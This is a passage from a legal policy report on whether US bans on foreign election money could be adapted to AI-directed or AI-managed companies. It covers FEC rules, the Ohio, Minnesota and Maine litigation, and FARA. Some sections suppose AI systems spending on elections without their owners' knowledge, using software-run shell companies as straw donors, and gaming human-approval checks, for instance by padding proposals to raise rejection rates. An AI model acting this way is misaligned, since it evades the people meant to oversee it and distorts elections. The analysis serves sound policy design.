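- give or promise money, or anything else of value, in connection with a federal, state or local election
- give to a committee of a political party
- make an expenditure or independent expenditure, or pay for an "electioneering communication", which is roughly a broadcast advertisement that names a federal candidate shortly before an election

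A separate clause bars anyone from soliciting, accepting or receiving a prohibited gift from a foreign national. A candidate who accepts a cheque from a foreign national therefore breaks the law, as does the donor.

The $200,000 of advertisements against the state senator is an independent expenditure, and it is not entirely clear from the statute alone that the ban covers it. The words "Federal, State, or local election" appear in the clause on gifts but not in the clause on spending. The FEC's rule, in eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, removes the doubt by applying the ban to spending in connection with any federal, state or local election. A legislature that copied the statute without the rule could leave it unclear whether the advertisements were banned.

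The rule also forbids anyone to knowingly give "substantial assistance" to a prohibited gift or purchase. This matters for independent spending because there is no candidate to refuse the money. A consultant who knowingly arranged the advertisements for a foreign client might be liable even though the client paid for everything.

### What a recipient must know

A campaign treasurer can't investigate every donor. The FEC's rule therefore applies only to people who knowingly solicit, accept or receive foreign money, but it defines "knowingly" broadly enough to cover some who never learned the truth. A treasurer acts knowingly if he or she:

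1. actually knows that the money comes from a foreign national;
2. is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that this is substantially probable; or
3. is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask, and does not make a reasonable inquiry.

The rule gives examples of signs that a donor may be a foreign national: the donor uses a foreign passport, gives a foreign address, lives abroad, or pays from a foreign bank. A treasurer who sees one of these signs can make a reasonable inquiry by getting copies of the donor's current U.S. passport papers, unless the treasurer actually knows that the money is foreign.

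This part of the ban is the hardest to adapt. Suppose an AI-managed company in Ohio sends a cheque to a candidate for the state legislature. The address is in Ohio, the bank is local and the owner signed the cheque, so a reasonable treasurer would have no reason to ask who decided to give the money. Even an email obviously written by AI would not help the treasurer identify an AI-managed company, since many assisted companies send those too.

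Even a suspicious treasurer would have trouble finding the equivalent of a passport to show that a human chose a company's donation. The company could supply a statement that a human officer made the choice, but it would be vouching for itself, whereas a government checks a person's identity before issuing a passport. A treasurer could meet the duty to inquire by collecting such statements and still learn little.

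### Penalties and straw donors

The range of civil fines for campaign finance violations rose in January 2025 to between $7,445 and $87,056, according to State and Federal Communications' *FEC Adjusts Penalty Amounts for Inflation* (2025). The penalty in a large case can be higher, because under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, the maximum for an ordinary violation is the greater of a fixed sum and the full amount of the contribution or expenditure. The fine for the advertisements against the senator could therefore reach $200,000. A rich company might treat that fine as an expense that doubles the price of the campaign, and discount it by the chance of not being caught.

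People who break the ban knowingly and wilfully may also face criminal fines or prison, as the FEC's *Foreign Nationals Brochure* warns.

The next section of the Code, 30122, bans straw donations. No one may make a contribution in another person's name, knowingly let their own name be used for such a contribution, or knowingly accept one. The ban applies to Americans as well as foreigners, but it is especially important for foreign money because a foreigner whose own name would attract attention needs to give under an American's name.

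The existing offence of using straw donors would also close one way around a ban on donations by AI-directed entities. If a barred company paid ten employees to give its money to a candidate in their own names, the employees would be straw donors. The offence is harder to apply to an owner who takes a dividend from an AI-managed company and donates it personally, because the money then belongs to the owner. The owner also makes the decision, unless they do whatever the software recommends.

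### Issue advocacy and ballot measures

The ban does not cover two large areas of political spending. One is issue advocacy, which the court in *Bluman* read the statute as allowing. A foreign company can pay for an advertisement that says a state senator voted to close a hospital and gives her office's phone number, as long as it does not tell people to vote against her. The clause on electioneering communications bans some advertisements of this kind, but only those about federal candidates.

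If the same rule applied to AI-directed entities, they could easily use this gap, because software can write a thousand versions of an advertisement without putting the words "vote against" in any of them. Closing the gap would mean restricting speech about issues, and the court in *Bluman* warned against reading its decision as support for that.

The other gap concerns ballot measures, in which voters decide directly on a law or a constitutional amendment. The Heritage Foundation's *Barring Foreigners from Participating in Referenda Elections* points out that whether the ban covers them depends on what Congress meant by "election". The FEC reads the word to cover only candidate elections, so a foreign company can help pay for a campaign to amend a state's constitution without breaking the federal ban.

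The history of the text offers an argument that the ban does cover ballot measures. Before 2002, the ban referred to elections "to any political office", which plainly excluded ballot measures, and Congress then dropped those words. But that rewrite was mostly about other things, and it left the Act's general definition of an election in place. A drafter who wanted an AI rule to cover ballot measures would do better to name them.

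### Ohio's law and the permanent residents

Many states have recently barred foreign money from ballot-measure campaigns. Ohio's law goes further than the others because it also covers lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), according to Akin Gump's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Ohio Ban on Political Contributions by Green Card Holders*.

Ohio's legislature banned election money from foreign nationals in 2024, after a referendum the year before had raised concern about foreign money. The legislation was part of a wider plan to make sure President Biden appeared on the state's ballot. The version that reached the House floor exempted permanent residents, but Republican lawmakers amended it to extend the ban to them, over the objections of some in their own party, according to the Herald-Star's *Ohio's law to ban foreign money stands* (2025).

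The law applies to small purchases as well as large ones. A permanent resident may put up a homemade yard sign, or one that a neighbour gave her, but may not buy one.

The advocacy group OPAWL sued, along with a homelessness organisation, two permanent residents, and an American who was married to one of them and feared prosecution for donating from the couple's joint account. A federal trial judge, Michael Watson, found that the law probably violated permanent residents' freedom of speech. He reasoned that if they could serve in the military, they should be able to make political contributions. He blocked enforcement against all foreign individuals but left the ban on foreign governments and parties in force.

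In October 2024, a divided Sixth Circuit let Ohio enforce the whole law while the case continued (*OPAWL*, 2024). The majority accepted that permanent residents have First Amendment rights and assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the limits on spending, but still thought Ohio would probably win. It read the precedents as recognizing a state interest in keeping all non-citizens out of self-government, and permanent residents are not citizens. In its view, military service did not change this, because Congress's decision to let some permanent residents serve did not bind Ohio.

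The judges said that how much evidence the government needs depends on how new and how plausible its justification is. Ohio needed little evidence because worries about foreign influence go back to George Washington's farewell address, and Congress had restricted foreign contributions since 1966. A state defending a ban on AI-directed entities could not point to a comparable history, so under the same reasoning, it would need to produce more evidence.

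Ohio also argued that it couldn't tell whether any of the foreign money came from permanent residents, because the organisations spending it did not have to name their donors. The majority accepted this as a good reason for a simple rule covering every non-citizen. A state could make a similar argument about AI, since outsiders can't easily tell an AI-managed company from an AI-assisted one. But a rule covering both would restrict companies whose American officers make all the decisions, and nothing in the opinion supports that.

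The same state would have more trouble with the majority's answer to the claim that the law was too broad. The judges reasoned that the law covers non-citizens everywhere, so the 11 million permanent residents are only about 0.14 per cent of the people it restricts. This is a strange way to measure a burden on speech, because most of the world's population will never want to spend money on an Ohio election. The judges added that the plaintiffs had not shown that permanent residents spend more on Ohio elections than other foreigners do. The same calculation would count against an AI law if a badly written definition covered both AI-directed entities and AI-assisted companies. Assisted companies almost certainly outnumber AI-directed entities by a huge margin, so most of the law's applications would be to the wrong companies.

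Judge Stephanie Davis dissented. Going by the majority's replies to her, she wanted firmer evidence and thought Ohio could have protected its elections with a narrower law like the federal one.

#### Two versions of strict scrutiny

In September 2025, a different panel of the Sixth Circuit reversed Watson's order, again by two votes to one, in *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership et al. v. Yost et al* (2025). Judges Raymond Kethledge and Eric Murphy agreed with the earlier majority but acknowledged that the law is uncertain. They wrote that the Supreme Court in practice applies two versions of strict scrutiny, one rigorous and one relaxed. The rigorous version requires the government to define its interest precisely and prove that the law serves it, while the relaxed version allows it to rely on a general interest and common sense.

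The judges chose the relaxed version for Ohio, partly because foreign influence is hard to document and partly because the law restricts people for who they are rather than what they say. Both reasons could apply to AI-directed entities. But the judges also relied on precedents about excluding non-citizens from government, which have no counterpart for software. They admitted that the choice of version might decide whether Ohio's law was constitutional, and it might well decide whether an AI law is constitutional too.

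Kethledge and Murphy also proposed a simpler approach, which was to base free speech rights against the states on the Fourteenth Amendment clause that protects the "privileges or immunities of citizens". Non-citizens could not rely on that clause. The argument could support restrictions on AI, but it would also threaten the speech rights of every company, including the bank that won *Bellotti*, because the Supreme Court has not treated corporations as citizens under the clause either. The theory was the view of two judges, and the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

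#### What the litigation settled

The lawsuit was dismissed in November 2025, and Ohio's Secretary of State, Frank LaRose, said that the ban had been "rightfully upheld". That somewhat overstates the outcome. The Sixth Circuit decided only that Ohio was likely to win on the rights of permanent residents. It left the trial court to decide two other claims, that the law was too vague and that no foreign national could be kept from spending on ballot measures. The earlier panel had said that ballot campaigns are even closer to self-government than candidate campaigns, which strongly suggests that the second claim would fail but is not a final ruling.

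The law also had effects outside Ohio. Federal political action committees (PACs), which pool donations and spend them on elections, can legally take money from permanent residents. Belinski and Koegel (2025), in *Ohio Bans Certain Federal PAC Contributions*, warned that PACs that accept such money could no longer take part in Ohio elections, although the state had issued guidance to make compliance easier. If one state banned money from AI-directed entities, national PACs would likewise have to separate that money or refuse it everywhere. They would also have to work out which of their corporate donors were AI-directed.

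### The ban with AI in place of foreigners

If the ban applied to any "AI-directed entity" instead of any "foreign national", it would not cover the assisted company, because the company's officers decide on the spending. The company might still have to reassure nervous treasurers about how it uses AI, but that would be a much smaller burden than a ban.

The AI-managed company could not give to candidates or pay for the advertisements against the senator, whatever its owner had told the AI about politics. In this respect the ban is cruder than the reasoning in *Bluman*.

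Much of the ban would also be redundant in federal elections, because corporations already may not contribute to federal candidates, whoever manages them. The ban would mainly add a restriction on independent spending, and this would be the hardest part to defend in court because *Citizens United* protects such spending by corporations.

An American who owns an AI-managed company could easily avoid a similar ban by transferring the company's money to himself, for example as a dividend, and then donating it. By contrast, if a Canadian company gives an American money to donate, the money still counts as foreign and both have broken the law. If the aim is only to make a person decide, a rule requiring human approval would do so more directly.

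The ownerless entity would fall under the ban, and no one could bring it into compliance by taking a dividend. Punishing it would be difficult, because the FEC could seek a fine only from whatever assets remained after it bought the advertisements, and there would be no owner or manager to send to prison. The rule on substantial assistance might therefore be the most useful part of the text, because it would apply to people who helped the entity, such as a consultant who placed the advertisements knowing who the client was.

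#### An AI that asks citizens to donate

An AI-directed entity might achieve more by asking people to donate than by spending its own money. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. Suppose an AI-managed company writes to 100,000 citizens and persuades 5,000 of them to give $40 each to the senator's opponent. The opponent receives $200,000, all from Americans.

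The ban on soliciting would not stop an AI-directed entity from asking citizens for money. It forbids people from asking a foreign national for money, so the AI version would forbid a campaign from asking an AI-directed entity for money.

The FEC's public guidance describes the law more broadly, as covering contributions "solicited, directed, received or made directly or indirectly by or from foreign nationals". Under that wording, it would matter who asked for the money. But the guidance summarises the statute and cannot add an offence to it. Other parts of the ban might still apply. If the 100,000 messages expressly urge people to support a candidate, the cost of sending them could count as an independent expenditure. The participation rule might also apply if the AI were running the candidate's committee. Both rules would be hard to apply to an entity that sent the messages cheaply and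 on its own account.

A legislature could create a new offence for fundraising by AI. This would restrict conversations with voters who then decide for themselves whether to give their own money, which goes beyond the ban's original purpose of keeping foreign money out. Requiring the AI to identify itself when it asks for donations would be less restrictive.

### The FEC's enforcement record

The FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties in the 12 months before it stopped functioning in 2025, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). The average was roughly $5,600 per case, less than 3 per cent of the price of the advertisements in the example, although cases that ended without a fine lower that average. The totals cover all campaign finance violations, so foreign money can account for only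 part of them.

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Opening an investigation or approving a settlement takes four votes, so no party can do either alone. If the commissioners split evenly, the complaint does not proceed. IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms?* reports that these party-line deadlocks were becoming more common before the shutdown. It also reports that Democrats accuse Republicans of refusing to enforce the law, and Republicans accuse Democrats of using the agency as a weapon.

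A successful case can end in a negotiated settlement called a conciliation agreement. The FEC cites one such agreement, with the American subsidiary of a foreign corporation, as an example of enforcing the rule on foreign participation in political decisions.

#### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC has lacked the four members it needs to act since the end of April 2025. One Republican commissioner left that January to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump then removed the Democratic chairwoman, Ellen Weintraub, who said her dismissal was illegal. The Commission lost its quorum when another Republican, Allen Dickerson, resigned in April. This was the fourth such loss in its 50-year history, according to Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum*. A third Republican left in October 2025, and the two remaining commissioners are both Democrats.

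Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. The chair, Broussard (2026), wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four." A four-member commission would still have to be unanimous in every enforcement decision, because each takes four votes.

By December 2026, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had lacked a quorum for 19 months, its longest such gap in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The staff still publish financial reports and accept complaints, but nobody can open an investigation or impose a fine. CBS News found that the backlog of enforcement cases had grown from 154 to 307 in a year. In 95 of those cases, the five-year period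 for seeking civil penalties in court is running out, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relies on press accounts of an internal FEC report.

In one stalled request, Representative Mike Levin, a California Democrat, asked the FEC to investigate allegations that the Hungarian government had funnelled money to the Conservative Political Action Conference, an annual gathering of American conservatives. Broussard replied that complaints could not proceed without four commissioners. She gave much the same answer to two other members of Congress who asked the agency in July 2026 to help keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections.

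Because of the shutdown, a company could not get an FEC advisory opinion today on whether an AI manager may buy political advertisements. Normally, a business that is unsure what the law allows can ask for such an opinion and is protected if it follows the advice. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now heads the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the lack of enforcement has encouraged campaigns to push the limits of the law. He also said that the FEC rarely acted quickly on complaints even when it had all its members.

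Criminal enforcement continues. The Justice Department does not need the FEC's votes to prosecute, as Garrett (2025) notes in a report for the Congressional Research Service. But criminal law covers only knowing and wilful violations, so it may not reach a careless treasurer or an owner who never looked at what the AI was doing.

### Straw donors and violations that nobody detects

Straw donors were central to the federal prosecutions of Prakazrel Michel, a rapper accused of passing on money from the Malaysian financier Jho Low, and of Lev Parnas, a businessman. Such schemes are difficult to detect from campaign reports alone, because the reports name a real American who is entitled to donate and omit the earlier payment from the true donor to the straw. Investigators usually also need bank records, a participant who is willing to talk, or similar evidence.

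For this reason, neither prosecutions nor FEC cases can show how much foreign money enters American elections. A small number of cases might mean that the ban deters people, that violators hide the money well, or that the FEC did not pursue them. In the Ohio litigation, the state said it could see foreign money arriving but could not trace it to individual donors. Political groups that don't name their donors have handled hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2026 elections, and nobody knows how many violations, if any, they conceal.

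AI-directed entities could make straw donations harder to detect. A person who wants 20 straws has to recruit 20 people, any of whom may later reveal the scheme. Bayern points out that one algorithm could form many companies, so a donor might instead use companies managed by software as straws. Each company would have its own name and bank account, and no employee would know where the money came from.

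Delaware's draft would make this riskier for an AIC, because its manager would have to keep a signed record of every action. Investigators with access to that record might learn more from it than from a reluctant human witness. But they would first need a reason to look, and an AI-managed company outside the Delaware scheme would not have to keep such a record.

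## How the law decides that a company is under outside influence

The federal ban does not treat American companies with foreign owners as foreign nationals, so regulators and legislators have tried two tests for when foreign influence should still limit such a company's political spending. One is whether a foreigner took part in the decision to spend, and the other is how many shares foreigners hold. An AI can take part in a decision but owns no shares, so the first test looks like the better model for AI-directed entities. But if its wording were copied exactly, it would cover almost any company whose staff consult a chatbot about politics.

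### The participation rule

Under the FEC's participation rule, 11 CFR 110.20(i), a foreign national may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" another person's decisions about election spending. "Person" includes companies, unions and political committees, and the rule applies to federal, state and local elections.

The Federal Election Commission's guidance *Foreign nationals* sets separate conditions on funding and control. The American subsidiary of a foreign corporation may run a PAC only if the foreign parent does not finance the political spending and U.S. citizens or permanent residents make all the decisions about running the PAC.

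Read literally, this guidance may already rule out letting an AI run a subsidiary's PAC. The subsidiary would fail the second condition, because an AI is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. But the FEC was presumably thinking of foreign executives and might not apply the wording so strictly.

#### American Pacific and Right to Rise

American Pacific International Capital (APIC) was a California company with a foreign parent. Two Chinese citizens, Gordon Tang and his wife Huaidan Chen, held a majority interest in the parent and sat on APIC's board, which Tang chaired. The board also included Wilson Chen, an American citizen and APIC's executive director, and Neil Bush, a brother of the presidential candidate Jeb Bush.

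The settlements published by the Federal Election Commission (2019) describe how the decision was made. In January 2015, Neil Bush asked Wilson Chen whether APIC would give to Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting Bush's brother. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums for independent spending but can't give to candidates. In February, Tang told Bush in Singapore that APIC might be interested if it could give legally. Bush then emailed Wilson Chen and Huaidan Chen a legal memorandum from the super PAC's lawyer. On Tang's instructions, Huaidan Chen wrote to Wilson Chen, "Gordon wants you to follow up this matter," and told him to check with APIC's own lawyer. Wilson Chen replied that he would. APIC gave $1 million in March and $300,000 in June.

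APIC argued that it had regarded Wilson Chen as the sole decision-maker, and that the money came from its American business. According to the settlement, APIC still broke the law "as a result of Tang's communications" about the possible gift. APIC and its three executives agreed to pay a $550,000 penalty. Right to Rise agreed to pay $390,000, because Bush had solicited foreign nationals on its behalf and it had accepted the money. The FEC did not find that APIC or its executives had acted knowingly and wilfully.

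The fines totalled 72 per cent of the donations and were then the third-largest penalty the FEC had ever issued, according to The Intercept's *Intercept Investigation Leads to Record Fines Over Foreign Campaign Contributions* (2019). *Statement of Reasons of Chair Ellen L. Weintraub* calls the investigation "all-too-rare". The investigation followed a series of articles in The Intercept and a formal complaint. The settlement came four years after the first donation. Much of the evidence was in emails between the people involved.

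#### Why a citizen's final say was not enough

The Federal Election Commission (2022) dealt more fully with the sole decision-maker defence in a case about Barry Zekelman, a Canadian who ran and partly owned the steel company Zekelman Industries. In 2018, one of its American subsidiaries, Wheatland Tube, gave $1.75 million to America First Action, a super PAC supporting President Trump's allies. Zekelman had got the idea of a donation from an outside lawyer and discussed it with Wheatland's president, an American. Wheatland's president swore that he then decided independently to donate, because Trump's trade policies suited the company.

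The FEC answered that a foreign national could not take part in the decision at all, even if someone else had the final say, and Zekelman had taken part. The companies paid $975,000. The Campaign Legal Center, which filed the complaint, described this as the largest fine ever for breaking the ban on foreign election spending. The commissioners accepted the settlement by five votes to one and took no further action against Zekelman himself, according to the FEC's *MUR #7613*.

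The FEC's analysis also describes how it decided other cases. A foreign intern at a party committee did not break the rule by doing online research and translation. Elton John did not break it by performing at a campaign fundraiser, since nothing suggested that he had a say in how the committee spent its money. But the FEC did find a violation when a foreign parent company's board helped decide whether its American subsidiaries should keep making political contributions. The FEC also says that foreign nationals must not take part in choosing the people who will make such decisions.

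That last point could already affect AI-managed companies with foreign owners. If a foreign investor in a Delaware AIC picks the AI that will decide on political spending, the FEC could say that a foreign national has chosen the decision-maker. This is an inference, since the FEC's statements are about choosing people.

### Counting foreign shares

Some legislators thought the participation rule missed the less direct influence of foreign shareholders. They passed laws that treat an American company as foreign-influenced once foreign ownership reaches a set percentage, whether or not any foreigner took part in a decision.

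Seattle adopted an ordinance of this kind in January 2020. It bars a company from spending on local elections if one foreign national owns 1 per cent of it, or if foreign nationals together own 5 per cent, according to *Foreign-Influence Laws*, a student article in the Virginia Law Review.

Minnesota's 2023 law used the same percentages for state and local elections and ballot questions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set out the law's terms in *Minnesota Chamber of Commerce v. Choi* (2025). The law also treated a company as foreign-influenced if a foreign investor took part, directly or indirectly, in decisions about the company's political activities anywhere in the United States. After each political payment, the chief executive had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was not foreign-influenced. A person who knowingly broke the law could go to prison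 for up to five years.

Maine's law, which voters approved in November 2023, targets foreign governments. According to the Maine Ethics Commission, it bars a company from spending on candidate elections and referendums if a foreign government, or an entity majority-owned by one, holds 5 per cent or more of the company. The company is also barred if such an owner takes part in its decisions about election spending.

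#### One company under three laws

Suppose the company that wants to run $200,000 of advertisements against a state senator has these shareholders:

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| The founder, an American citizen | 70% |
| American funds and individuals | 24.7% |
| A foreign government's investment fund | 3% |
| A retired dentist in Toronto, a Canadian citizen | 0.8% |
| Small investors in Europe, none with more than 0.2% | 1.5% |

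Foreigners own 5.3 per cent of the company in total. Under the Seattle and Minnesota percentages, the company is over both limits, because the government fund holds more than 1 per cent and foreign holders together own more than 5 per cent. It makes no difference that the founder could outvote every other shareholder combined. Maine's law would let the company spend, because the fund holds less than 5 per cent.

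If the fund bought another 2 per cent, Maine would bar the company too. If the fund instead sold its whole stake to Americans, the foreign total would fall to 2.3 per cent, no foreign holder would reach 1 per cent, and the company would pass all three percentage tests.

None of these trades would matter under the federal participation rule. But if the founder asked the dentist which senator to oppose, and the dentist helped to choose, the dentist would break the rule even with a 0.8 per cent stake or no stake.

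#### How many companies the percentages would catch

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports the 1 and 5 per cent thresholds, checked 111 companies in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It found that 74 per cent had a single foreign owner above the 1 per cent threshold, and 98 per cent exceeded the 5 per cent threshold for all foreign owners combined. Among smaller listed companies, only 28 per cent exceeded the 5 per cent threshold. Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group that helped develop the model for these laws, says that the thresholds would cover 98 per cent of companies in the S&P 500. This applies the result for 111 companies to the whole index, where the true figure is probably also very high.

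The thresholds would also affect many actual donors. The research group OpenSecrets examined corporate money in six states, including Minnesota, and found at least 800 donor companies above one of the thresholds during the 2022 election cycle. For large listed companies, a law like Seattle's comes close to restoring the ban on corporate election spending that the Supreme Court struck down in *Citizens United*. Most small private companies would be unaffected because they have no foreign shareholders.

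### What the courts did with the percentages

The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce sued before the state's law took effect. One of its members, a cannabis company, had a Canadian shareholder with 19.5 per cent of the stock and wanted to support candidates who favoured legal cannabis. Judge Eric Tostrud blocked the law temporarily in December 2023 and permanently in February 2025.

He accepted that Minnesota had a compelling interest in preventing foreign shareholders from controlling or influencing a company's election spending, but the state lacked evidence that this was happening. State officials admitted that they knew of no case in which a minority foreign investor had influenced a company to make a political payment in Minnesota. Their expert, the law professor Sarah Haan, testified that such influence was probably happening but that nobody would know, because it would be secret.

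The officials also cited APIC, but its foreign owners held a majority stake in its parent company. Tostrud compared citing APIC to justifying a 25-mile-an-hour limit throughout Minnesota by pointing to a driver who went 100 miles an hour in California.

He found the law too broad because it would bar political spending by a company whose only foreign investor was passive, held 1 per cent and had no vote. He also found it too narrow because it left out unions, partnerships and non-profit groups, and did not stop a foreign board member who owned no shares from directing a company's political spending. The law counted foreign individuals only while they were outside the United States, so a company could become free to spend when its foreign owner visited the country.

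Tostrud thought that the federal participation rule was a less restrictive way to achieve the same thing. This is slightly awkward, because he had also called Minnesota's participation test "virtually boundless", and both rules cover direct and indirect participation. But the federal rule bars only the foreign national from taking part in the decision and still lets the company speak, whereas Minnesota's law barred the company from speaking because a foreign investor had taken part. A law on AI could likewise either keep AI out of certain decisions or bar companies from speaking if they let AI make them. Tostrud's reasoning suggests that the first approach would be easier to defend.

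He demanded much stronger evidence than did the Sixth Circuit judges who let Ohio enforce its ban on foreign money. A state that restricted AI-directed entities could face either standard, depending on where someone sued. If it lost, it may also have to pay the challenger's legal fees. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Commerce Group Gets Fees in Political Contribution Row* (2025) reports that the Chamber won about $707,000 in fees and expenses.

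Maine's law has done only slightly better, although it covers far fewer owners. Two electricity companies, Central Maine Power and Versant Power, challenged it along with media associations and individual voters. A federal judge blocked it in 2024, and the First Circuit agreed in 2025 that it was probably unconstitutional, according to a court filing by Versant Power (2025). A filing by Central Maine Power Company (2026) quotes the First Circuit as describing a "targeted" effort by the law's supporters to silence "particular companies". Both filings come from companies that wanted the law struck down.

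In autumn 2026, the trial judge granted part of the companies' request for a final ruling and permanently blocked important parts of the law (Erikson, 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*).

Seattle's ordinance remains in force. Free Speech For People reported in January 2026 that nobody had challenged it or a similar law that San Jose passed in 2024. The lack of challenges is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, since no court has had to decide.

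### Do shareholders decide what a company says?

*Foreign-Influence Laws* argues that the percentages are unconstitutional because shareholders have little power over a company's political decisions. Executives usually choose which candidates to support, and someone with 1 per cent of the shares may not learn of the choice until afterwards. Its author supports campaign finance reform as a matter of policy, which makes the conclusion a little more persuasive.

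Free Speech For People replies that a small stake carries a lot of influence when most shareholders don't vote. In a large company, a holder of 1 per cent is usually among the ten biggest shareholders and may be the biggest. Until 2020, federal rules let anyone with 1 per cent put proposals to a shareholder vote, and securities law requires investors to disclose a stake once it reaches 5 per cent. These facts show that small shareholders can influence a company, but not that foreign ones use that influence to choose candidates, which was the evidence Tostrud found missing.

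The group also makes an argument that doesn't depend on influence. If corporations have speech rights as "associations of citizens", in the words of *Citizens United*, then a partly foreign-owned company is at best a mixed association and has a weaker claim to those rights. The source of the money also matters because, as Justice Stevens pointed out in that case, shareholders have the final claim on a company's assets and so in effect pay for its political advertisements.

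If any foreign money turns a company into a mixed association, as this argument holds, the threshold should be zero. Free Speech For People concedes that one could arguably go that far, but it chose 1 and 5 per cent because shareholders may gain influence at those levels, so its thresholds still depend on the claim about influence. Tostrud rejected the ownership argument, writing that no case holds that a company stops being American because foreigners own some amount of it.

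The ownership argument would not apply to an AI-managed company that belongs to an American, so supporters of a restriction on AI would have to argue from influence over decisions, the argument on which the share-counting laws did worst in court. They could have better evidence than the defenders of those laws, who could not show that a passive foreign shareholder had picked a candidate. An AI-managed company's records might show exactly how its AI chose which candidate to support.

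### What to measure when the outsider is an AI

A cap on foreign shares would miss AI-directed entities, because the AI-managed company may belong entirely to a U.S. citizen and the ownerless entity has no shareholders. A law could instead require citizens to own some minimum share of any company that spends on elections. The "associations of citizens" argument would support this rule, which would exclude the ownerless entity but not an AI-managed company owned by a citizen.

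#### Participation by AI

A legislature could copy the participation rule by barring AI systems from directly or indirectly participating in a company's decisions about election spending. Both the AI-managed company and the assisted company, whose AI proposes political campaigns, would break this rule. Because the FEC tolerates clerical work, software might still be allowed to translate an advertisement or look up a voting record. But an officer probably couldn't ask a chatbot which state senate races were close and where $200,000 would have the most effect, since discussing a possible donation was enough to count as participation in the Zekelman case.

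The federal rule can be this strict because its purpose is to keep foreign nationals out of the decision entirely, so the FEC doesn't have to work out whether Zekelman or Wheatland's president had more influence. But a legislature that wants to permit AI advice has to distinguish advice from control, and the participation rule provides no way to do that.

#### Formal authority

Another possible test is who has the authority to decide under the company's own documents. This is easy to apply to a Delaware AIC, whose AI agent would be its manager by law. The test would not cover the assisted company, because its officers hold the authority, or ordinary companies that use AI tools.

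But the owner of an AI-managed company could pass a test of formal authority just as easily by staying on as formal manager and signing whatever the software recommends. The test would therefore catch only companies that are open about using AI managers. APIC used a similar defence when it claimed that Wilson Chen was the sole decision-maker, and the FEC did not accept that claim at face value.

#### A human veto

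The owner of the AI-managed company could call the power to replace its manager a veto over everything the company does. If a power to intervene counted even when unused, only the ownerless entity would fail the test.

A stricter version would depend on what happens if the humans do nothing. In the assisted company, no money moves until an officer approves the payment, whereas in the AI-managed company, the advertisements run unless the owner stops them. Bank and payment records could show this difference, so it would be fairly easy to check. It would also be easy to get around, because the owner could require human approval for each payment and then hire someone to approve them all without review.

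#### How often the human says no

A regulator might therefore look at how often the person who approves the AI's proposals rejects one. Suppose an AI divides the $200,000 campaign against the senator into 400 purchases of $500, each with its own text and audience, and sends them all to an officer on the same day. The officer spends two hours on them, rejects two and approves the rest.

That works out at 18 seconds per proposal and a rejection rate of 0.5 per cent. If each proposal is 300 words long and the officer reads 240 words a minute, reading one takes 75 seconds, so the officer could have read at most 96 in two hours. The officer therefore decided on at least 304 of the 400 proposals without reading them in full.

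This may be approval in name only. But suppose that a week earlier, the same officer had studied the senator's voting record, decided to oppose her, set the budget at $200,000 and told the AI to buy the advertisements. The 400 approvals would then be details, and skimming them would be no more suspicious than a marketing director's failure to read every invoice. The speed and the rejection rate are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the officer or the AI decided to oppose the senator.

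The rejection rate is also easy to manipulate. If the AI added 40 hopeless proposals for the officer to turn down, the rate would rise from 0.5 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but the same advertisements would run. A low rate can also have innocent causes, such as clear instructions or software that has learned what the officer dislikes. A legal minimum rejection rate would catch ordinary companies that buy online advertising through automated systems and approve it in bulk.

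An auditor could get better evidence by planting 20 proposals that break the company's written instructions. If the officer approved 18 of them, the auditor could conclude that the review is a formality. But the test would show only whether the officer pays attention to the proposals, not who decided to oppose the senator.

#### Who made the political choices

The best test for separating the assisted company from the AI-managed one would be who decided whether to spend money on this election, which candidate to support or oppose, and how much to spend. If a person made all three decisions before the company spent any money, the company would count as assisted, even if software wrote every advertisement and picked every audience. An ordinary firm that uses AI to buy and write its advertisements would pass without changing much. The AI-managed company would fail if its owner learned about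 the senator only after the advertisements had run.

It would be hard to prove whether the owner or the AI made the choice. A dated instruction naming the senator and the budget, written before the AI began buying advertisements, would be better evidence than 400 clicks. The owner could still have copied it from the AI's recommendation, though. A law could reasonably accept this, since people are free to take bad advice about politics, but it would then guarantee only that a person had looked at the choice.

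The case is harder when an owner gives the AI a standing instruction to oppose any legislator who votes to raise business taxes, because the AI still chooses which senator to oppose. The FEC has considered a foreign board that helped decide whether its subsidiaries' contributions should continue, and its treatment of that board suggests that setting a general policy counts as taking part in the decisions made under it. By that reasoning, both the owner and the AI took part in choosing the senator, and a legislature would have to decide whether the owner's part was enough.

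The ownerless entity would fail unless the AI hired a person to make the three choices. This is plausible, since an AI manager already hires the staff at Andon Market. The FEC bars foreign nationals from choosing the people who decide on political spending, and a similar rule for AIs would be worth adopting, because an officer whom the AI had hired and could dismiss for refusing would be little check on it.

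## Registration and disclosure under the Foreign Agents Registration Act

FARA requires disclosure but does not forbid foreign influence, so a version for AI would allow the advertisements against the state senator as long as voters were told who was behind them. The hard part is deciding who should register and on whose behalf, because FARA covers people who act for foreign principals, while an AI usually acts for a person.

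### Who has to register

The *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938*, as later amended, requires a person to register if they act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and do certain kinds of work in the United States. No contract or payment is necessary. The Act also covers people who work for an intermediary that a foreign principal directs or largely finances, so a foreign ministry can't avoid the law by hiring a lobbyist through an American front company.

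Almost anyone outside the United States counts as a foreign principal, except an American whose home is in the United States. The term covers private individuals, such as a retired dentist in Toronto, as well as governments, political parties and companies.

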